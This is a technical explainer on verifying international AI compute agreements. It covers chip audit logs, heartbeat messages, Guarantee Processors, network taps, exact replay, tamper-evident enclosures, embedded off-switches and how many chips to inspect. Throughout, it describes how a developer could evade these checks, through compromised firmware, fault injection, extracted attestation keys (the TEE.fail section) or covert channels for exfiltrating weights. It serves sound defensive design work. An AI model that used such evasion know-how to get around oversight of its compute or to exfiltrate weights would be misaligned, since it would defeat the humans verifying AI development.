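A cheaper option is a single server that keeps its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly sends the root to outside witnesses. Each witness checks a proof that the server has only added entries since the last root, then signs the new root. If inspectors accept only roots with enough signatures, the server can't show them conflicting histories unless witnesses help it. The witnesses can't detect an entry that the server acknowledged but never added to the tree, so the Prover's receipts are still necessary. The receipts may not help if the Prover and the server collude, because the Prover can throw them away.

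### What a silent chip shows

A central server lets the Verifier look for missing entries across all the chips without visiting them. Shavit models the random snapshots as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the probability that it takes none in t days is:

```
P(no entries) = e^(−f × t)
```

With 0.1 snapshots a day, the formula gives a probability of e^(−3), or roughly 5 per cent, that a chip's log will be empty after thirty days. Among 1,000 honest chips, about 50 will have empty logs, and a much higher number is hard to explain by chance.

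| What the firmware does on 1,000 chips over 30 days | Expected silent chips | Expected total entries |
|---|---|---|
| Records every snapshot | 50 (usually 36 to 64) | 3,000 (usually 2,890 to 3,110) |
| Records nothing on 10 chips | 59 | 2,970 |
| Records nothing on 50 chips | 97 | 2,850 |
| Skips one entry in ten on every chip | 67 | 2,700 |
| Records nothing on any chip | 1,000 | 0 |

Counting the chips that log nothing works best when the firmware stops recording entirely on a few chips. The total number of log entries is more useful when the firmware skips a small share of entries on every chip. Neither count would reliably detect ten silenced chips, but ten are too few for the training runs that these rules mainly concern.

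A larger fleet can hide more silenced chips. Of 100,000 honest chips, about 4,980 would send nothing for thirty days, and that number could easily vary by 140 by chance. A hundred silenced chips could therefore go unnoticed, although a thousand could not. After ninety days, only about 12 honest chips would still have sent nothing, so the hundred would be noticeable unless the Prover had moved its forbidden run to different chips every few weeks.

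These calculations assume that the chips were on, which the Prover may deny.

### Regular "still running" messages

The Verifier can check whether the chips were on by requiring each one to send a signed message at fixed intervals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a frequent "all OK" signal to show that nobody has tampered with a device, with an investigation if the signal doesn't arrive on schedule. If an accelerator sent a message every hour, the server should receive 720 in thirty days. The server could then tell a chip that was on but had no snapshot due from one that was off or disconnected.

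Each message should contain a fresh nonce from the server, the number of log entries so far and the latest hash in the chain. These messages would commit the chip to its current log every hour, even when it had no new entries to send.

Compromised firmware that can still use the signing key can send all 720 messages on time and skip every snapshot. Even so, if 300 of 1,000 chips reported that they were running all month but had no entries, the Prover could no longer claim that they were off. But the firmware could also send false entries at the expected rate, and then the fleet would look normal.

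The firmware could also stop the messages while the chip keeps working, so that the chip appears to be off. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters as one way to check that chips operate continuously. A meter doesn't rely on the accelerator's firmware, so it could still show a server drawing full power while all its chips were supposedly off, which would need an explanation.

### A separate processor on the data path

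The Guarantee Processor in the FlexHEG proposal could record what the accelerator does without relying on the accelerator's firmware to write the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* places this processor between the accelerator and the rest of the world, with a secure enclosure around both.

Its transparent logging option follows Shavit's scheme but stores the hashes in secure hardware and gives auditors the full snapshots and code. The processor could also record network activity and the kernels that the accelerator runs (small programs that each carry out a step such as multiplying two matrices).

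The Guarantee Processor could plug into a spare slot in the server and request the contents of the accelerator's memory. However, Petrie and Aarne warn in their April 2025 technical report that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the replies, because the replies pass through several other components. The record would then be false even though the accelerator's firmware had not written it. At the time of the report, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from accessing the memory this way.

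A stronger design uses an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter the accelerator. The Guarantee Processor can record this traffic without relying on the accelerator to report it, and can block the traffic if the developer breaks a rule. The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so designing it requires less knowledge of the chip's internal workings.

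An interlock doesn't directly observe the calculations inside the chip. To check them, the Guarantee Processor could repeat a random sample and compare the results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, so the processor would need roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power to check the work of one unit.

A record of kernels would be much larger than a list of snapshot hashes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten kernels a second and that describing each one might take a kilobyte. That comes to about 860 megabytes a day, compared with little more than a kilobyte a year for Shavit's hashes. If 100,000 accelerators worked on the same task, their combined record would grow by a gigabyte every second, which is too fast for each device to keep a copy of it for long.

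For a rule about total computation, the devices could keep running counts instead. For example, accelerator A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If B reported only a total of 3,000, A might add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The interlocks avoid this double counting by attaching a list to the data, with a separate count for each contributing accelerator. A then receives a list showing 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which adds up to 3,000. A list of a million accelerators would take up roughly 30 megabytes.

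Each interlock still needs a count of the operations its accelerator has performed. If the count comes from the accelerator's performance counters, compromised firmware might report too low a number. Petrie and Aarne also suggest estimating the count from the kernels or power use, which would let the Verifier compare several sources.

### Trust, cost and retrofitting

The Guarantee Processor is a new component that all parties have to trust. They could inspect its open design and scan randomly chosen chips to check that the factory followed it. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and accept any result that at least two of them produce. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using three may make sabotage more likely, because a single compromised processor might be able to interfere with the accelerator.

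Transparent logging also requires the developer to reveal sensitive information, and auditors may need a long time to understand unfamiliar code. The parties could keep the logs sealed unless there is an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or give regulators access after a delay. Both options protect trade secrets but mean the Verifier might discover a violation long after it happened.

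Petrie and Aarne think the most promising retrofit is to modify or replace the network card that connects accelerators to the rest of the cluster. These cards already contain programmable processors, and data-centre operators can buy them from different suppliers. But large cloud companies have built their own systems around their cards, so replacing them could be expensive. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept an extra cost of roughly 1 to 2 per cent at most in typical cases, or 5 per cent if regulations required the system. These figures are not estimates of what the hardware would cost.

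In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. These measurements can help identify a workload, but the prototype is much simpler than an interlock. They expect that early FlexHEG devices may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they support.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a connection, usually without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use them. Taps would be simpler to add to an existing data centre than a full interlock, but what they can record depends on where the Verifier installs them.

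| Connection | Approximate data rate | What a tap there would miss | Difficulty of retrofitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its high-bandwidth memory | 3 terabytes a second | Work that stays inside the compute chip | Extreme, because the chip and memory share a package |
| Direct links between nearby accelerators | 900 gigabytes a second | Work within one accelerator | Very high, because the links are fast and often proprietary |
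| Network card | 100 gigabytes a second | Traffic over the direct links | Moderate, because operators can replace the card |
| Data centre's outside connection | 12.5 gigabytes a second per typical link | Everything that stays in the building | Lowest, because there are fewer connections |

Baker and colleagues focus on traffic inside the data centre. In their protocol, the Verifier installs tamper-evident taps on every accelerator or, more practically, every server. The taps record random samples of the traffic, including kernels. The Verifier then re-runs some of the kernels on chips that both sides have secured, to check that the instructions do what the Prover claims. Finally, the Verifier must establish that the recorded traffic is consistent with the declared workload and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

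Even without a complete solution, the record from such a tap could contradict an accelerator's log. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results. If a server's chips had logged no activity for a month while a tap recorded heavy traffic between that server and others, the Prover would have to explain the difference. Compromised firmware could change what the accelerator sent but couldn't erase traffic the tap had already recorded.

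The taps have to sample traffic because recording all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds or less. They can't read encrypted traffic unless the Prover provides the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping those keys only on chips that the Prover supervises. The Verifier might need one tap per accelerator, or millions in total, to get precise results. Fewer taps would cost less but leave more room for undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues think this approach suits agreements that can tolerate some of it.

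### Committing to all outside traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on a data centre's connections to the outside world. The slower traffic makes it practical to hash everything instead of a sample. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research nonprofit, places similar taps around groups of accelerators and describes the rest of the process:

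1. The taps hash all traffic between the group and the outside. Ideally, they use fixed circuits and no software, which leaves less for an attacker to exploit.
2. The hashes travel along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the Prover and the Verifier receive the same ones. Both store them and note the time.
3. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else. It keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, with a list of what it contained.
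4. Later, the Verifier chooses some hashes at random. The Prover gives the matching data to isolated computers in its own building, supplied separately by the Prover, the Verifier and a third party.
5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work that supposedly produced it, and looks for violations.
6. The computers release a result only if they agree.

The Prover fails the test if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the re-run gives a different result or the computers disagree, the parties investigate, because a technical fault might be the cause. The taps operate continuously, so a gap in the hashes would be more suspicious than a silent chip in Shavit's scheme. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign the roots of Merkle trees to reveal whether the Prover has dropped hashes before they reach the Verifier.

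If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, however many records there are in total. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Random checks therefore work well for detecting large violations but can easily miss a few forbidden uses among millions of permitted ones.

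### Repeating a computation exactly

Accelerators round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If the Verifier has to accept small differences, the Prover can use them to hide information in the output. Cankaya argues that a replay can match the original output exactly if the Prover avoids operations whose order can vary with timing and records how it ran the model. These details include the model's weights, the type of chip, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Usually, only this last number changes while the model is in use. He has built a program that demonstrates this kind of replay, but has not optimized it for speed.

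The computers that repeat the work must also not leak the Prover's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes the re-running would happen in a data centre that all parties trusted, and calls this "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid the need for one by letting each side rely on its own computer and comparing the outputs before anything leaves the building. This still requires strict isolation, because the Verifier's computer would handle the Prover's model and customer data, and he warns that leaking even a few bits could matter.

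### Hidden channels and training inside the building

A Prover could hide information in the timing of network packets or in parts of their headers that normally contain arbitrary numbers. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would prevent both by retiming the packets and replacing the numbers with random ones that both parties help to generate. Passive optical splitters let each party check what the other's equipment sends, so they don't have to trust the same processor. Both parties must trust the splitters, but these are pieces of glass with no computing circuits, so they are much easier to inspect than a chip.

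The design depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection leaves the building. Radio signals and power lines could also carry data. Cankaya thinks that keeping these channels below a few kilobits a second is more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leave the building. At that rate, a Prover could still smuggle out roughly 125 characters of text a second from a secret model.

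Taps on the outside connection make it harder to get a secretly trained model or its answers out of the building without an explanation, but they don't record the training run inside. Cankaya says that to monitor training, the Verifier would need to put the whole training cluster inside one monitored boundary or tap the much faster internal connections. Even with a single boundary, the taps would record only what crossed it. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe internal taps in later work.

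### Cost and prototypes of network taps

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. Cankaya wants the complete system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He also wants it to use existing components so that a data centre could install it within weeks or months. Nobody has yet tested whether a full-scale system can meet these goals.

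The parts are at different stages of development. Companies already sell taps that capture ordinary network traffic, and Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden channels from packet headers and timing. Cankaya believes this is the most advanced device of its kind, but that a treaty would probably require a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has built. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether passive splitters can work on the fastest connections inside AI data centres.

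The complete arrangement still needs testing by people trying to defeat it. Cankaya's draft also leaves basic practical questions open, including how to install and power the taps securely, where to put the Verifier's equipment, and how one party's processor could reliably raise an alarm when its result differs from the other party's.

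## Physical tampering and inspection of chips

The protections described so far assume that the Prover can't get inside the component that holds a key, counter or record. But the Prover owns the chips and the building, so it can take an accelerator out of service, move it to a laboratory and work on it for months.

### An owner with the chip in hand

An owner can practise tampering on spare chips, which an outside intruder usually can't do. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, ruining fifty H100s would cost about $1.5 million, a small sum for a government or a large AI company.

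O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. Chipmakers need similar equipment to find faults in their own products. Newer chips have smaller features and more layers of metal, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit and for an inspector to find a malicious one hidden in the design.

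A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an attack that takes a day of laboratory work per chip would be slow and hard to hide. Physical access is most dangerous when work on one chip reveals something that can be used against the others, such as a shared key or a firmware flaw. The Prover could then attack the remaining chips through software, without touching their packaging.

Someone with physical access can also deliberately cause a fault, a momentary error in a circuit. If the fault occurs while a chip is checking a firmware signature, the chip may accept and run unauthorized firmware. An attacker can therefore defeat secure boot without a signing key or a bug in the checking code.

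Chips can resist physical tampering by repeating important checks and comparing the results, or by using sensors that detect abnormal voltage and reset the chip. NVIDIA has added such countermeasures to its GPUs. However, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, as of April 2025 NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

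Attestation should still expose the unauthorized firmware, because its hash would differ from the approved one. To hide it, the Prover would also need to falsify the measurement or obtain the chip's attestation key.

### TEE.fail and the vendors' replies

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked trusted execution environments (TEEs), the processor features that confidential computing depends on. They extracted attestation keys from current Intel server processors whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date. With these keys they could sign reports for software that had no protection.

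The attack affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. They also passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running the work outside any protected environment, and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own.

The keys came from the CPU, and the researchers do not describe extracting one from a GPU. The result is therefore most serious for logging schemes that rely on the host, such as Shavit's fallback for accelerators without attestation. A Verifier that relies only on the accelerator's own key still has to make sure the report comes from the accelerator it meant to check.

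Intel and AMD responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists two generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, and restates the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published its own reply. Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that all three companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to resist, and that none states this prominently. All three still promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats.

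Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last because Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't fix it in current CPUs. Some users have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or by accepting only particular CPUs known to be in one. This makes sense for a customer who trusts the data centre, but it doesn't help a Verifier when the Prover owns the data centre.

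### Tamper evidence and tamper response

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the resources to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if only some attackers do. A tamper-evident device only shows inspectors that it was attacked, while a tamper-respondent one acts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

Which of these the parties need depends on what they want to establish:

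| Purpose | What the device must do |
|---|---|
| Show that nobody physically altered the chip since the last inspection | Keep a visible mark until the next inspection |
| Stop an intruder from copying the key that signs the log | Delete the key before the intruder reaches it |
| Guarantee that the chip will obey a rule in future | Disable the accelerator before the intruder can bypass the rule |

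An audit log concerns past activity, so tamper evidence may be enough if the Prover wants to avoid being caught. However, an inspector would only discover tampering at the next inspection. If the Prover had opened a chip and copied its key, every entry signed since the last clean inspection would be in doubt. If the chip deleted its key when it detected tampering, the Prover could not use the key to forge new entries.

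Tamper evidence can't enforce a rule about future use, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes permanently disabling the accelerator for cases where the adversary doesn't mind being caught.

### Seals, sensors and unclonable enclosures

The simplest evidence comes from seals and continuous video, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear materials. Most data centres have cameras, although a Verifier would need to control its own. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

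A stronger design puts the accelerator in an enclosure with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which a circuit inside measures continuously. Another design sends radio waves inside the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and sudden changes in temperature.

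Several independent sensors are safer than one, because an attacker might disable a single sensor first. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the sensors check and trigger one another. The sensors need power, so the enclosure has to include a battery or capacitor for when the mains supply is off. Protection may have to start at the factory and continue during shipping, or someone could alter the chip before it arrives.

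A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for constant power. It uses small, random differences that arise in manufacturing and that nobody can reproduce exactly. In a PUF enclosure, the differences are in the walls:

1. When the accelerator starts, a circuit measures the electrical properties of the walls.
2. It derives a secret key from these measurements.
3. The accelerator uses the key to decrypt its stored secrets, which could include the key that signs the log.
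4. The circuit then monitors the walls and deletes the derived key and any decrypted data if it detects tampering.

Damage to the walls changes the measurements, so the accelerator can no longer derive the key, even if the damage happened while the power was off. A Prover that broke in and replaced the enclosure would get a different key. The accelerator would then fail its next attestation challenge, alerting the Verifier without an on-site inspection.

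The first step may take several seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure also needs active sensors. The key also passes through ordinary circuits while the accelerator uses it, and advanced equipment might read it there. The designer should place those circuits where nobody can reach them without breaking the enclosure's walls. The more common PUFs, which are built from a chip's memory cells, don't protect the rest of the chip in this way.

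A PUF is less reliable for disabling an accelerator. The manufacturer could encrypt the firmware so that only an intact enclosure can unlock it, but Petrie and Aarne note that one readable copy of the firmware would be enough for attackers to get all their accelerators working. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

### Destroying keys, or the accelerator

Commercial security modules already delete their keys when they detect tampering. In April 2025, four such products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held level 4, the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been successfully attacked. Both companies publish little about how their protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge them.

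Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but that the attack's cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal for an audit log because a Prover might have to repeat the attack on thousands of accelerators.

To enforce rules about future use, the enclosure has to destroy something the accelerator can't work without. Stored electrical charge could burn out critical circuits, and it might be possible to add this to existing designs. Antifuses, which form a permanent connection under high voltage, could disable the chip from within, but the designer would have to build them in from the start. Researchers have also proposed a thin layer of reactive material that melts part of the chip.

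Chipmakers may resist such features. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA objects mainly to controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. An enclosure that reacts to a break-in acts locally, and the owner could know about it in advance, but it would still be a built-in way to destroy an expensive product.

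An audit log doesn't need such a drastic response to tampering. The enclosure should delete the signing key but keep the entries, which the Verifier can still check with the public key. If it erased the log too, the Prover could get rid of incriminating entries by drilling a hole in the enclosure.

### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

Most research on tamper protection concerns small devices such as smart cards and microcontrollers, which produce little heat, but NVIDIA's B200 GPU can give off up to 1,200 watts. A tamper-protection enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can contain the cooler, but air or liquid has to pass through its walls.

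For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensing would detect changes in the foam. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its own liquid in a closed loop and pass only the heat through the wall.

Repairs are another difficulty, because a sealed enclosure is most secure if no one ever opens it. An enclosure around a whole tray or rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain a part that fails, and a single break-in gives access to every accelerator inside. The operator could include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. This is easier where all the accelerators connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, than in Google's TPU grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

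Even if each enclosure gave only one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about a hundred a year, or one every three or four days. If each alarm only deleted a key, the Verifier would have to send someone to examine the accelerator and register a new key. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the losses would reach $3 million a year, or 1 per cent of what the accelerators cost. Each alarm might also interrupt a training run that depends on thousands of chips working together.

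Frequent false alarms would weaken the evidence too. A Prover could hide a few real break-ins among a hundred false alarms, so the Verifier would have to investigate them all.

### Security blocks throughout the chip

An enclosure protects everything inside it with one boundary. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, instead spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip, and does that job only if it has recently received permission:

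1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorizes use.
2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip is switched on, so cutting the power doesn't help an attacker. To use the chip without permission, the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits next to them. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion.

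This makes faults much less useful to an attacker, who might defeat one signature check but would have to defeat thousands in different places. The blocks could also make their checks at random times, and each could contain a fault detector that resets its allowance. Physically editing thousands of circuits on every chip would be harder still, since the most common editing tools aren't precise enough for the smallest modern features. As with the Guarantee Processor, auditors could check a sample of finished chips for changes made at the factory.

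Petrie suggests an extension to his design in which each block signs log records. Compromised firmware could probably withhold these records but couldn't forge them, and missing records from thousands of blocks would be noticeable. However, each block would need a private key, which an owner could try to extract, whereas the blocks in his main design are safe from key theft because they hold only a public key. A block that only directs data would also have little information about which model the chip was training.

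Petrie leaves the log to future work, and the off-switch has practical problems. Only the leading chip designers could add it, and faulty blocks might stop legitimate work. Each request for permission would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry the operators of isolated data centres. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret, billion-dollar project outside government. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious aim.

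### Inspecting a sample of chips

Shavit expects the damage from most physical attacks to be very hard to hide from inspectors, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. The Verifier selects chips at random from a list of everything the Prover owns. For each one, the inspector does three things:

1. Check that the serial number matches the chip selected. This also shows that the Prover still has the chip and has not secretly resold it.
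2. Read the hashes of the weight snapshots from the log, to compare with the training transcripts that the Prover has reported.
3. Check that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism, including the part that authenticates firmware.

Compromised firmware could interfere with the first two steps if the inspector relied on it to report the serial number and the log. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can also read it physically. The inspector also needs a way to read the log without going through the firmware, such as a direct connection to the component that stores the log.

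Inspectors can visit the data centre, which is efficient if it holds several of the selected chips. A Prover that doesn't want them inside could remove sensitive parts such as disks and send the servers to a neutral site. The component that holds the log would have to stay in the server. A long delay between selection and inspection would give the Prover time to repair damage or alter the records.

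### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier needs to find only one chip with an incriminating entry from each forbidden run. Shavit calculates the number of inspections as follows:

```
s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) ] · (Tm/T)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| H | Amount of training computation that the rule allows, in operations (here H is not the hash function) |
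| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day |
| T | Length of the training run in days |
| C | Number of chips the Prover owns |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period in days |

The Prover needs at least H/(aT) chips to perform H operations in T days. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly selected chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip made at least one log entry during the period. Multiplying these two probabilities gives x, the chance that one inspection finds an incriminating entry.

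The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − x)^s, and the Verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives s. The last factor, Tm/T, spreads the inspections over several monitoring periods if the run lasts longer than one period.

Shavit applies this to Chinchilla-280B, a projected training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The Prover has 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The run and the monitoring period both last thirty days, chips average 0.1 snapshots a day, and the Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

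The Prover needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.82 per cent of its total. About 95 per cent of these will have made an entry, so x is 3.63 per cent. The formula then gives 62.3 inspections every thirty days, or about 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, which is slightly too high, apparently because he replaced log(1 − x) with −x, a common approximation for small x.

The calculation ignores snapshots from the first H operations, because the Prover could legally have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers runs of at least 2H operations. To have the same chance of catching a run half that size, a Verifier would have to halve H in the formula, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

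A Prover gains little by changing the number of chips in the run. With fewer chips, the run takes longer and passes through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time never lowers that chance, because the run still produces the same number of snapshots on average, spread over more chips.

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, making it harder to find at any one of them. The Verifier would have to treat all their chips as one stock and inspect more of them. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year if there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International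 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If looking for subtle tampering took a full working day per chip, the Verifier would need more than a thousand inspectors.

### When firmware has wiped the logs

Shavit's formula assumes that an inspector who selects the right chip will find the entries it made. The following extension, which is an illustration and not part of his paper, allows for compromised firmware. Suppose the firmware has wiped the logs without trace on a share q of the chips in the forbidden run. The chance that one inspection finds an incriminating entry is then x multiplied by (1 − q). With the other figures from the Chinchilla-280B example:

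| Share of the run's chips with wiped logs (q) | Chance per inspection | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.63% | 758 |
| 0.5 | 1.81% | 1,530 |
| 0.9 | 0.36% | 7,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.036% | 77,200 |
| 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

Sampling still works fairly well if the Prover tampers with only some of the logs. Even if the Prover wiped 90 per cent of them, the Verifier could detect the run by inspecting about ten times as many chips. But if the Prover can compromise the firmware on one chip, it can probably do the same to every identical chip, so q is more likely to be close to 1 than to 0.5.

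If wiping a log leaves a mark, inspectors can still detect the tampering. Suppose the Prover has wiped every log in the run, but inspectors recognize the damage on half the wiped chips they examine. Each inspection then has a 1.91 per cent chance of detecting it, half of 3.82 per cent, and about 1,450 inspections a year are enough. If inspectors always recognize the damage, they need only about 720. This is slightly fewer than with untampered logs, because even chips that never made an entry would show the damage.

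A purely software compromise may leave no mark. If the Prover exploits a flaw in properly signed firmware, the seals remain intact, the serial number is correct, and the stored firmware matches its approved hash. Sending the server to a neutral site could remove any remaining traces, because unplugging it clears the chip's working memory. An inspector who reached the chip while it was still running might find some sign of the takeover in that memory, but only with a way to read it that didn't depend on the compromised firmware.
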